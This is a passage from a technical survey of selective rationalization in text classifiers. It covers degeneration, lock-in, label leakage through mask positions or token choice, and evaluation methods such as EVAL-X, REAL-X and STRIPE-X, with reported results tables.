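A comma is useless here because the other selector can copy it. If 95 per cent of reviews in each class contain a comma, the second selector can pick one as often as the first, so the comma doesn't help the discriminator tell their rationales apart. But suppose "gross" occurs in 8 per cent of negative reviews and 1 per cent of positive ones. The second selector can pick it in at most 1 per cent of its reviews. With balanced classes, a rationale containing "gross" then comes from a negative review eight times out of nine. The first selector therefore does best by picking words that the second can seldom pick.

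Chang and colleagues prove this only for a simplified case, in which words occur independently given the label and the selectors pick them independently. Real selectors use the whole review to choose words. The copying argument probably extends to more complicated codes if the second selector is good enough to imitate them, which again depends on training.

When selecting about 10 per cent of the words, CAR raised token F1 from 56.2 to 59.9 per cent on beer appearance and from 47.5 to 50.9 on palate, but lowered it from 57.3 to 40.1 on aroma. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to the annotations, which often mark praise and complaints together, while CAR selects evidence for one side. They also found that CAR sometimes reached the required number of words by including some with the right sentiment about the wrong aspect. CAR selects a rationale for each label, so its task differs somewhat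 from that of the 2016 design, which predicts the label from the rationale.

### A predictor that receives a little of everything

A2R, the remedy that Yu, Zhang and colleagues propose for lock-in, adds a predictor with soft attention. The selector gives each sentence or word a weight. The usual predictor receives only the top-weighted ones, while the second predictor receives the whole text, weighted. It therefore continues to learn about a smell sentence with a weight of 0.1, and can signal that the sentence deserves more. The two objectives are

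$$\min_{\text{predictor}}\; \mathcal{L}_r + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{JS}, \qquad \min_{\text{selector, attention predictor}}\; \mathcal{L}_a + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{JS},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_r$ and $\mathcal{L}_a$ are the prediction losses from the picked and the weighted text, and $\mathcal{L}_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the two predictions differ. The attention predictor is only for training, so at test time the label again depends on the picked words alone.

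Under certain assumptions, the loss with soft attention is convex, so it has no hill between the two sentences. But its minimum may put most of the weight on the less informative sentence, because the predictor has access to both. The divergence term is meant to pull the solution back towards weights that also work for hard selection.

On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised token F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 per cent for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. It made no real difference for appearance, where the 2016 model showed no severe lock-in. This pattern fits the diagnosis well. But when the predictor had trained on first sentences for 20 epochs, A2R failed on palate as completely as the 2016 model. Setting $\lambda$ to zero, which leaves selection to a plain attention model, also failed, with an F1 of 2.2 per cent. Yu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cause may be vanishing gradients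 in the overtrained predictor rather than lock-in as they define it, though the result is the same for a user.

They also argue that attention that gives some text exactly zero weight, as in Guerreiro and Martins's SPECTRA, should still suffer from lock-in, because the predictor learns nothing about that text. They did not test this, and SPECTRA's rationales are fairly consistent across seeds, which suggests that the problem is at least not severe for SPECTRA.

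### Sharing, multiplying and slowing down

FR keeps the objective of the 2016 design, including the penalties on length and switches, but makes the selector and the predictor share an encoder, the network that turns words into vectors. Only their final layers are separate. Because the encoder also has to process full reviews for the selector, it can't specialize in whatever fragments the predictor receives.

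Liu and colleagues offer a proof that, at the optimum, FR's predictor gives the same output for any two rationales made only of uninformative words, so hyphens could no longer stand for a label. The proof assumes that the model fits the data perfectly, so it doesn't cover lock-in, which is a failure to reach the optimum. One step also looks doubtful. They infer that if an extra uninformative word leaves the prediction unchanged, the selector's other picks are unchanged too, but two different rationales can lead to the same prediction.

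The experiments are more convincing. The first table gives token F1, in per cent, for a repeat of the test with a predictor initially fitted to first sentences.

| Aspect and epochs of pretraining | 2016 design | A2R | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 72.8 |
| Aroma, 15 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 69.6 |
| Aroma, 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 |
| Palate, 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 57.7 |
| Palate, 15 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 54.5 |
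| Palate, 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 |

Liu and colleagues took the figures for the other two models from the A2R paper, where the models picked whole sentences. FR picks words, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in the last row is too large for that mismatch to explain.

They also tested a skewed selector. Before joint training, they taught the selector to pick the first word of a review if the label is positive and to leave it out otherwise. They stopped this pretraining once the selector's choice matched the label in a given share of reviews, and then trained both networks together on the palate aspect.

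| Code's accuracy at the start (%) | 2016 design: label accuracy | 2016 design: token F1 | FR: label accuracy | FR: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 63 | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| about 66 | 83.9 | 42.7 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| about 71 | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
| about 76 | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

In the bottom row, the 2016 model has its highest accuracy and its worst rationales. FR's rationales degrade much less, but its F1 is still below the 67.0 it reached without any skew. FR can also predict the right label for a poor reason in ordinary training. When judging one hotel's cleanliness, it selected remarks about breakfast and friendly staff.

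With normal starts, FR had a token F1 of 82.8 per cent on appearance, 73.4 on aroma and 67.0 on palate, compared with 72.3, 58.1 and 65.5 for the 2016 design. In the same comparison, a word-level version of A2R scored 57.4 on palate, well below the 2016 design, although A2R was ahead of that design in its own paper. A remedy's performance evidently depends a good deal on who implements it and whether it picks words or sentences.

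Liu and colleagues also found that the 2016 design usually produced better rationales when its predictor learned more slowly than its selector. The best result came with a predictor learning rate about one fifth of the selector's. A slow predictor has less time to fit bad early selections. A later method from the group, DR, builds on unequal learning rates. But Liu and colleagues considered finding the right ratio laborious, and a code that minimizes the loss is still a solution at any learning rate.

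*MGR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains several selectors with one predictor. The predictor receives more varied rationales, in which meaningful pieces appear more consistently than any one selector's quirks. The paper reports F1 gains of up to 20.9 per cent over earlier methods. The method should help most when the selectors make different mistakes, but several may well pick the first sentence of every review if it is easy to select.

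DAR (2024) adds a classifier trained on full texts. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an additional module that aligns the rationale with the original input. A classifier trained on whole reviews has not learned to link a lone hyphen to a label, so a rationale that works only as a private code between the selector and the predictor should fail the comparison. But a rationale could still pass if it contained the complete set of opinions plus an extra article, such as "the", that served as a code. The classifier may also have learned to predict smell from remarks about taste, in which case a rationale containing the wrong sentence will pass.

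*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), a later paper in the same series, credits FR with the strongest improvement against degeneration. It also acknowledges an argument that some of these remedies aren't guaranteed to prevent degeneration, which it traces to spurious correlations.

### Do pretrained encoders make it worse?

Most of these remedies were developed with small recurrent networks, typically a GRU. A comparison by Yuan and colleagues on beer aroma suggests that BERT picks worse rationales than a GRU, even though it represents language better. The table gives token F1 in per cent, and G-RAT uses an additional module to guide the selector.

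| Encoder | 2016 design | FR | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, one layer | 41.8 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| GRU, three layers | 44.9 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| BERT | 32.0 | 39.5 | 38.4 |

A larger GRU helps and BERT hurts, so size alone is not the problem. Yuan and colleagues took the BERT results from another team's experiments on the same filtered reviews, so differences in tuning could explain part of the gap. BERT also may not always hurt. On film reviews, the A2R paper lists a token F1 of 32.2 per cent for a BERT version of the 2016 design and 24.1 per cent for its own recurrent version.

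Yuan and colleagues also counted outright failures. A review is a failure if the model predicts the correct label, but the rationale contains at most a share $\theta_1$ of the human-marked words, and at least a share $\theta_2$ of the selected tokens are punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. The rates for the BERT version of the 2016 design were as follows.

| | $\theta_2 = 0.3$ | $\theta_2 = 0.4$ | $\theta_2 = 0.5$ |
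|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1 = 0.2$ | 47.7% | 30.7% | 12.4% |
| $\theta_1 = 0.3$ | 69.8% | 44.9% | 17.5% |

They report significantly lower rates for the GRU than for BERT, although BERT's label accuracy was higher (82 per cent compared with 78). However, the lower thresholds for $\theta_2$ are too lenient to identify nonsense. For example, the phrase "a nice aroma of caramel and some light hops on the nose", from one of their reviews, is a good rationale for aroma, yet 5 of its 12 words are articles, prepositions or conjunctions. Even by the fairer measure, in the right-hand column, the model gets at least one review in ten right for no visible reason.

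Their main explanation is that BERT mixes so much context into each word's vector that the vectors become hard to tell apart. They measured how much the vectors of the words in a hotel review differ, layer by layer, in base and large versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. In all six models, the differences were much smaller in the final layer than in earlier ones. A selector that works from the final layer therefore has trouble telling "caramel" from "of", and a strong predictor can then fit whatever words it receives.

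Yuan and colleagues' second explanation is less secure. They trained a GRU and a BERT classifier to be equally good at judging appearance, then applied both to text about aroma and palate. BERT did better on these aspects, which they interpret as a stronger spurious correlation. It could equally mean that BERT is better at recognizing praise and complaints of any kind. In their example, BERT correctly judged a beer's aroma and palate as negative although its appearance was positive, while the GRU called everything positive. Still, a predictor that can use remarks about any aspect from the start does put less pressure on the selector to find the right aspect.

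Their remedy, PLMR, uses roughly the first half of BERT as the selector and the rest as the predictor. The selector's last layers drop irrelevant words step by step, before the remaining ones absorb too much from them. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,h\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}\big) + \mathcal{L}_s,$$

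where the first two terms are the prediction losses from the rationale and from the full text, $h$ is an increasing function, and $\mathcal{L}_s$ controls length and continuity. At 10 per cent of the words, token F1 on aroma was 64.0 per cent, compared with 32.0 for the 2016 design with BERT and 49.1 for the best earlier BERT method. Without the matching term it was 59.5, so most of the gain seems to come from the new selector. PLMR also beat the best GRU model in a separate comparison, 69.2 to 66.2.

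The design may give up the guarantee that motivated select-then-predict models. Yuan and colleagues define the rationale as masked input words, but their predictor consists of BERT's later layers and takes the selector's internal states as input when it classifies the full text. If it also takes those states as input when it classifies rationales, they can carry information from words that the reader never sees.

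## How the choice of words can carry the label

A selector that picks 20 words from a 200-word review can choose from about $2^{90}$ masks, and a positive or negative label takes only one bit to transmit. Even if the rationale must be a single stretch of 20 words, it can start at any of 181 positions, which is enough for more than seven bits. The unpicked words usually leave blanks that show which positions were picked, so the predictor can learn to get the label from the choice of words, whatever the words mean.

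A model with spare capacity doesn't necessarily use it. Any selector that responds to the text picks different words from different reviews. The problem arises when the choice of words gives the predictor information that the words themselves don't contain.

### Five channels

| Channel | Example of a code for "positive" and "negative" | Can a reader see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | first word; last word | yes |
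| Number of words | one word; two words | yes |
| Choice of tokens | full stop; comma | yes |
| Fractional mask values | "the" at 0.9; "the" at 0.2 | only if the display shows the values |
| Contextual vectors | internal states that already contain the verdict | no |

In an experiment with images, the positions of the selected regions encoded the label. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) adds four solid rectangles to pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4. The trained masks selected the rectangles and frequently avoided the digit, yet the classifier was about 99 per cent accurate. Revealing an extra patch of the picture at random cut its accuracy to about 33 per cent for some digits. Some of that drop may have occurred because the masks were unfamiliar to the classifier, since further training on randomized masks raised the worst digit's accuracy to 70.3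 per cent.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes the code made of full stops and commas as a hypothetical case. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* gives a real example that comes close. A reviewer describes a beer as "murky" and "semi-opaque honey", the label for appearance is positive, and the 2016 model's entire rationale is one full stop. The example is admittedly cherry-picked, so it shows only that this can happen.

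A label carried by fractional values, such as HardKuma's, is harder to notice. Two reviews could have the same rationale, "the", while the predictor receives the word at different strengths. The fraction could even be the selector's estimate of the probability that the review is positive.

Passing contextual vectors to the predictor breaks the rule that it may receive only the picked words, but codes based on positions, counts or tokens do not. Blocking one of these codes doesn't block the others. Even if a model always picks the same number of words and passes them on without gaps, its choice between a comma and a full stop could still carry the label.

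### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, turned this concern into two definitions. Let $s$ be a particular mask, $x_s$ the words it picks together with their positions, and $x_{\bar s}$ the words it leaves out. A selector has no label leakage if, for every text and mask that can occur,

$$p(y \mid x_s) = p(y \mid x_s,\, z = s).$$

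The left side covers all texts with these words in these positions, while the right side covers only those where the selector picks these words. Suppose that half of all reviews with a full stop as their ninth token are positive, but the selector picks that full stop only in positive reviews. The left side is then 0.5 and the right side is 1. The predictor trains on examples from the right side, so a full stop becomes a perfect sign of a positive review even if it has no connection with the label in the data. Puli and colleagues define "encoding" by nearly the same condition.

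A selector has no feature leakage if the same holds for the unpicked words:

$$p(x_{\bar s} \mid x_s) = p(x_{\bar s} \mid x_s,\, z = s).$$

Oosterhuis and colleagues illustrate both kinds of leakage with two independent random bits whose sum is the label. All four combinations are equally likely.

| First bit | Second bit | Label | Predictor receives | Labels consistent with this value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
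| 1 | 1 | 2 | first bit is 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | second bit is 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | second bit is 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing | 0, 1 or 2 |

The selector reveals three of the eight bits in the table and hides the other 62.5 per cent. But each row gives the predictor a different input, so it can learn the correct label for all four rows and work out the hidden bits. In the first row, the revealed 1, on its own, would leave the label equally likely to be 1 or 2. The predictor can be certain that it is 2 because this selector reveals the first bit only when both bits are 1. In the last row, the predictor can be certain of the label without receiving any bits.

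Without leakage, revealing the same share of bits allows an accuracy of at most about 69 per cent. A single bit doesn't help, because the best guess is right half the time with or without it. The best policy is therefore to reveal both bits in a random 37.5 per cent of cases and neither bit in the rest.

Bayes' rule shows what a selector must do to avoid label leakage:

$$p(y \mid x_s,\, z=s) = p(y \mid x_s)\,\frac{p(z=s \mid x_s,\, y)}{p(z=s \mid x_s)}.$$

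The fraction equals 1 only if the probability of this selection does not depend on the label, given the picked words. The same argument applies to the unpicked words. Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it picks. Finding one unpicked word whose replacement changes the probability of the selection is enough to prove that a selector leaks.

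This condition is so strict that a selector that reads the whole text will almost always violate it. Suppose a selector picks the single most negative word in a review. If it picks "bad", the review can't contain a more negative word such as "terrible", so the choice leaks information about the unpicked words. Most readers would consider this a sensible way to choose evidence, so the definitions identify leakage without measuring how much it matters.

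Oosterhuis and colleagues also argue that feature leakage implies label leakage whenever features and labels are correlated. This seems too strong. A selector might skip "gross" in reviews that mention the shape of the glass. If the shape has nothing to do with the rating, picking "gross" reveals that the review doesn't mention the shape, but nothing about the label beyond what the word itself reveals.

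They also tested trained models on a task with ten random bits, $x_1$ to $x_{10}$, where the label is

$$y = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{5} x_{2i-1}\,x_{2i}\Big)^2.$$

Because there are only 1,024 possible inputs, the best accuracy that a selector without leakage can reach can be approximated for any number of revealed bits. L2X, INVASE and TabNet, another feature-selection method, all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two bits, even though a label of 25, for example, requires all ten bits to be 1. The models could train on every possible input, which makes a code easy to learn, so the result doesn't show how well such codes work on new data.

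### Why the best solution can be a code

Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training can reward leakage even when it reaches its optimum. Their first lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty grows with every feature picked. Under these assumptions, the optimal selector picks at most one feature.

The proof constructs a code that assigns each class its own feature, such as the first word for "positive" and the second for "negative". The selector classifies the full text and picks the feature assigned to that class. The predictor checks which position has a word in it and outputs the corresponding class with certainty. No other solution can have a lower prediction loss, and any solution that picks more features has a higher penalty. This holds for every positive penalty weight, so tuning the weight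 can't remove the problem. A target for the selection rate would exclude the one-word solution, but a code that uses 20 words predicts just as well.

Such codes are also possible when the labels are noisy, because the selector can transmit a probability instead of a class. A 200-word text has 201 masks with at most one picked word, enough to signal the probability of a positive label in steps of half a percentage point. It has 20,101 masks with at most two picked words, enough for steps of a hundredth of a percentage point.

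A test on handwritten digits produced almost exactly the solution in the lemma. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X's selector and predictor together and limited the selector to one pixel per image. The predictor identified the digit with 96.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.8 per cent for a model that received the whole image. The position of one pixel among 784 can carry up to 9.6 bits, and distinguishing ten digits takes only 3.3. The pixel's value was almost useless. EVAL-X, a separate model trained on random subsets of pixels, identified only 11.4 per cent of the digits from the same selections, about the same as guessing. In the same experiment, another jointly trained model encoded the digits 1 and 7 by selecting few pixels or none.

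The second lemma concerns features that only decide which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, doctors should look at images of the heart, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A good explanation would include the troponin value, because it is the reason for looking at one image rather than the other.

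According to the lemma, joint training favors leaving such features out. The proof compares a selector that picks the troponin value and the relevant image with one that picks only the image. The second selector's predictor can infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal, so predictions are equally good in both cases, but the second selector has a smaller penalty. The proof requires each branch to use a different set of features, because otherwise the mask wouldn't reveal the branch. It also compares only these two selectors, and a more compressed code might do better than both.

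Trained models showed this tendency, though less completely than the lemma predicts. Jethani and colleagues used three artificial datasets with eleven random numbers per example, where the sign of the eleventh decides which of two formulas generates the label. Across the datasets, L2X picked the eleventh number in 24 to 62 per cent of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47 per cent. They attribute these selections to incomplete training in INVASE and to a limit in L2X that left room for extra features. REAL-X, a method designed to prevent leakage, picked the eleventh number every time, but INVASE still predicted the labels slightly better, so checking accuracy would not have exposed what was missing from INVASE's explanations.

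### Codes made of plausible words

Zheng and colleagues construct a text model in which the rationale is clearly irrelevant. An ordinary classifier first reads the whole review. The selector then picks the first word if the prediction is "positive" and the first two words if it is "negative". A second classifier learns to reproduce that prediction from the picked words, which it can do just by counting them. For the swamp-water review, the rationale would be "really cloudy", and the second word would matter only because it brings the count to two.

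They then disguise the code. The selector now picks the three most positive words if the hidden classifier predicts "positive" and the three most negative if it predicts "negative". A single network learns to imitate both the classifier and the selection rule, so the finished model has the usual two parts, a selector and a predictor. A rationale such as "gross", "swamp" and "washed" would look reasonable. But if the hidden classifier had wrongly predicted "positive", the selector would have picked the three most positive words from the same review.

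Zheng and colleagues conclude that the disguised model is as hard to interpret as the classifier inside it. This is true of how the model reaches its decision, but a reader can still check whether the picked words describe the beer. Their construction shows only that such a model is possible. They argue that a flexible selector could learn the same behavior by itself, but they did not train one that did.

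An example from Puli and colleagues shows how selecting a meaningful word can reveal more about the label than the word itself does. Some reviews begin "My day was terrible" and go on to call the film either "good" or "not great". The others call the film "not great" or "terrible" and add that the day was not great. If all four versions are equally common, the fourth word is "terrible" in three of them, and two of those three are negative about the film. A predictor given only this word should therefore assign a negative label a probability of two thirds. If the selector picks the word only when the label is negative, that probability rises to 1. The rationale for the negative review that begins "My day was terrible" would then be "terrible", which describes the reviewer's day.

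Jacovi and Goldberg call a related failure the dominant selector. The selector bases its decision on one piece of text, then passes the predictor another piece that will lead to the same decision. In their film review example, the selector decides from "Iran" but passes on "disappointed". Suppose that 60 per cent of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, but that the figure is 90 per cent for those that also contain "Iran". If the selector picks "disappointed" only when "Iran" is present, the predictor learns to treat "disappointed" as a 90 per cent reliable sign of a negative review. The extra reliability comes from "Iran", which the predictor never receives. This is label leakage by the definition above, even though "disappointed" is relevant and the predictor may well treat it as a complaint.

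Training a selector to imitate human rationales encourages this, because people avoid giving a country's name as the reason for a bad review.

Jacovi and Goldberg also compare two hypothetical models that both classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One selects only the word "nice", and the other selects several passages, including criticism. A user who wants to know whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision can't tell from the first rationale, because the selector may have taken sturdiness into account before selecting "nice". Both models have the same architecture, and it doesn't guarantee that the second rationale is an impartial summary, though that rationale looks safer because the predictor seems to weigh the evidence itself.

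### Predicting decisions from the mask alone

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its readers don't expect. The mask itself may encode the label, or an arbitrary link between tokens and classes may, such as one based on the number of capital letters. The label may also follow by default, when the rationale contains no evidence for any other class.

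This idea is broader than leakage because it depends on what readers expect. A selector that always picks the last punctuation mark of a review ignores the words, so its choice conveys nothing beyond the mark itself. If positive reviews end in exclamation marks more often than negative ones, the predictor can still use the mark, but most readers would find the explanation baffling.

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for labels in the mask by training a recurrent network to predict each model's decisions from the zeros and ones alone. The table gives the network's performance in per cent. Elec is a set of product reviews, 20News has twenty classes, and a dash marks cases where training did not converge.

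| Dataset | Chance | 2016 model | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| SST | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Elec | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

Almost every score is above chance. FRESH's scores are lower than the 2016 model's on four of the five datasets they share, which fits the idea that separate training makes codes less likely. On the fifth, Evidence Inference, FRESH's score is higher.

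Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the test doesn't prove that the predictor uses the signal. A mask can reveal the label even when the selector picks words only for their relevance. If unhappy reviewers tend to give their verdict at the end, such a selector will pick later words in negative reviews. Human rationales would sometimes fail the same test, as in e-SNLI, where the annotation rules made the position of the highlighted words depend on the label. Chance is also a low baseline, because always guessing a model's most common decision could beat it.

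A mask is also as long as its text, and that length alone may be informative. In a second test, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict decisions from the length of the picked text and its counts of capital letters and various punctuation marks. As a baseline, they used the same measures for the full text. On IMDB the baseline reached only 51.2 per cent, so review length is unlikely to explain the 69.1 per cent in the table. On AGNews it reached 41.4 per cent, as high as the score from the 2016 model's masks, so length could account for much of the result there.

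In every testable case, the selected text revealed more about the label than the full text did. For the 2016 model, the score rose from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent on IMDB and from 41.4 to 46.8 per cent on AGNews. For FRESH, it rose only to 52.5 and 43.3 per cent. Selection evidently concentrates some information about the label in punctuation, capitals and length, but most of these gains are small.

Another experiment in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* tests whether a predictor can learn from text chosen without regard to the label. The selector was trained only on the length and continuity penalties, so it picked an essentially random 10 per cent of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments still classified about 95 per cent of the training reviews correctly for aroma. A classifier trained on full reviews was right on only about 58 per cent of the same fragments, which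 suggests that they contained little evidence of the label.

Memorization seems to explain the high accuracy better than the paper's explanation, which is that the selector had added correlations. The selector never received feedback about the label, so nothing in its training would have led it to develop a code. The predictor also did much worse on reviews outside the training set, whereas a code would carry over to new reviews because the selector would keep using it. The experiment does show that a predictor will readily learn from fragments with almost no relevant content.

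## Detecting and preventing label leakage

The predictor's accuracy can't show whether the label has leaked, because the predictor trained on the selector's picks and may have learned to infer the label from which words were picked. Detecting a leak requires a second way to predict the label from the picked words, one that doesn't depend on why the selector picked them.

### EVAL-X

A classifier trained on full texts is unsuitable for testing rationales because it was not trained on reviews that are nine-tenths blank. A wrong answer may mean that the rationale is poor or only that the input is unfamiliar. ROAR, an evaluation method from 2019, therefore trains a new classifier on the masked inputs. But if the selector picks the first word of negative reviews and the last word of positive ones, the new classifier will learn this rule from its training examples, just as the original predictor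 did, and this positional code will get a perfect score.

EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains its evaluator on masks that have nothing to do with the text. For each training example, a coin flip decides whether to keep each input:

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid r \odot x)\big], \qquad r_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5).$$

$r$ is the random mask and $q$ is the evaluator. At the optimum, $q$ is the true probability of the label given the kept values alone. Researchers then feed the evaluator the words the selector picked. Since the first word of a random review reveals little about the rating, a selector that encodes the label by picking the first or last word should score close to chance.

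The table shows results on handwritten digits. REAL-X is the method Jethani and colleagues propose. BASE-X is a control that uses the same gradient estimator and penalty but trains its two parts jointly.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor (%) | EVAL-X accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

All four predictors look about equally good, and the methods differ clearly only in the second column. On chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's predictor was 75.0 per cent accurate, but EVAL-X was only 54.0 per cent accurate on the same selected regions. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 of these X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

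A low EVAL-X score is harder to interpret when the rationale is short. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each word during training, the evaluator sees about 72 of the 145 words in an average beer review, with a standard deviation of six. A 14-word rationale is almost ten standard deviations below that, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X agreed well with separate models trained on each subset of input features, but that check is feasible only when there are few features.

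High EVAL-X scores don't rule out label leakage either, as Hsia and colleagues showed on film reviews. They had an ordinary classifier predict the label from the full review, then selected the words that most favored the predicted class in the training data, so the rationale depended on the classifier only through its predicted label. The classifier was 92.5 per cent accurate, while EVAL-X was 61.5 per cent accurate from one such word, 83.7 per cent from ten and 92.4 per cent from a hundred. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10 per cent as detection, so the method went undetected when it selected ten or more words.

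The selected words do favor the predicted class, so EVAL-X correctly scores them as informative, but it does not detect that the selection is one-sided. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) give the example of a hospital discharge summary that implies a 55 per cent chance of readmission. Omitting "denies" from "denies chest pain" might raise the apparent chance to 80 per cent. They prove that a method that knows the true label can select words that predict it better than the full text does. A method that uses only the model's predicted label cannot do this on average, but it can still make the predicted class look too likely in individual cases. FRESH has this weakness when its scores come from gradients of the predicted class. To address the problem, Jethani and colleagues favor selections that keep the probabilities of all the labels close to those implied by the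 full text.

### REAL-X

REAL-X trains the model's own predictor the way EVAL-X trains its evaluator. The predictor trains only on randomly masked inputs, while the selector learns to pick a few inputs from which this predictor gets the right label. Signaling the label by selecting the first or last word is useless because the predictor never trains on the selector's picks and so can't learn what they stand for.

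The drawback is that one predictor must handle every subset of the input. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) point out in *Hide&Seek* that the number of subsets grows exponentially with input length. On artificial data, 2.6 to 10.7 per cent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.1 to 3.1 per cent for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to requiring the predictor to work with random selections.

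In the digit results, REAL-X's predictor is seven points more accurate on REAL-X's selections than the EVAL-X evaluator, even though both have the same training objective. The selector has probably learned to exploit that particular predictor's mistakes.

A selector can also leak the label when the predictor is perfect. An example is the earlier case of two random bits whose sum is the label, with a predictor that infers the label only from the revealed values.

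| Bits | Label | Selector reveals | Best guess from the revealed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | both | 2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | both | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | nothing | 1, the most common label |
| 0, 1 | 1 | nothing | 1, the most common label |

This selector reveals half the bits and every prediction is right, whereas the best possible accuracy at that rate without leakage is 75 per cent. The selector withholds the bits whenever the default guess is correct, so anyone who knows how it works can read the label from an empty rationale. The predictor has learned no code, and EVAL-X would also report 100 per cent accuracy.

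This helps explain why Oosterhuis and colleagues found that REAL-X, like the jointly trained methods, beat the limit for leak-free selectors on their ten-bit task. Puli and colleagues also found leakage in REAL-X. In one test, each image had four patches, and the color of two of them determined whether the label came from the animal in the upper or the lower picture. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected the relevant animal and never the color that made it relevant. Jethani and colleagues had reported that REAL-X always selected the deciding feature, but in their work it could select several features.

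### Measuring the leak

Puli and colleagues call an evaluation a weak detector if it never gives its best possible score to a leaking selector, and a strong detector if it ranks every selector without leakage above every selector with it. They prove that EVAL-X, when scored by the average log-probability of the true label rather than by accuracy, is a weak detector but not a strong one. They also prove that ROAR is not even a weak detector. Their proof considers a test that predicts the label from the inputs the selector didn't pick. If a selector always picks the one input that matters in a given example, the remaining inputs are useless for predicting the label, so the selector gets the best score even though it hides what made that input matter.

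Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the leak itself:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi, \qquad \phi = \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_s;\, y \mid x_s)\big].$$

$E_s$ is 1 if the selector picks exactly the mask $s$ and 0 otherwise. The mutual information $I$ measures how much information $E_s$ adds about the label once the picked values $x_s$ are known. There is no label leakage exactly when $I$ is zero for every selection. The table applies both measures to the two-bit task, using natural logarithms and $\alpha = 20$, the value in Puli and colleagues' experiments.

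| Selector | Bits revealed | EVAL-X | $\phi$ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always both bits | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first bit | 50% | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Both if equal, otherwise none | 50% | −0.35 | 0.35 | −7.28 |

EVAL-X ranks the leaking selector above the non-leaking one that reveals the same number of bits, and STRIPE-X reverses the order. A selector without leakage can't score below the evaluator's score with no input, which is −1.04 here, so a lower score is a sign of leakage.

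For any two selectors, one leaking and one not, a large enough $\alpha$ is guaranteed to rank them correctly, but how large depends on the pair. With $\alpha = 20$, a selector with the same EVAL-X score as the leaking one above would stay over the threshold if its $\phi$ were less than about 0.035. Separate networks also have to estimate both terms, and their errors can make a non-leaking selector score too low or a leaking one too high.

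Puli and colleagues tried STRIPE-X on rationales from the language model Llama 3. The reviews followed a template with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, and some ended with a sentence saying to swap the two. They prompted the model to select every word its choice was based on. In more than 70 per cent of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence. The STRIPE-X score, computed over only the five most common selections, was −2.78, well below the threshold of −0.69. With free-form reviews, almost every selection would be unique, so its probability would be much harder to estimate.

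### Revealing the input step by step

Oosterhuis and colleagues wanted to rule out leakage from the start, with a selector that meets their condition: the probability of a selection depends only on the values it picks. Formally, for any two possible texts $x$ and $x'$ and any mask $s$,

$$x_s = x'_s \;\Rightarrow\; p(z = s \mid x) = p(z = s \mid x').$$

Their two-bit selector, which reveals the first bit only when both bits are 1, violates this. If the first bit is 1, changing the second from 1 to 0 lowers the probability of revealing the first bit from 1 to 0.

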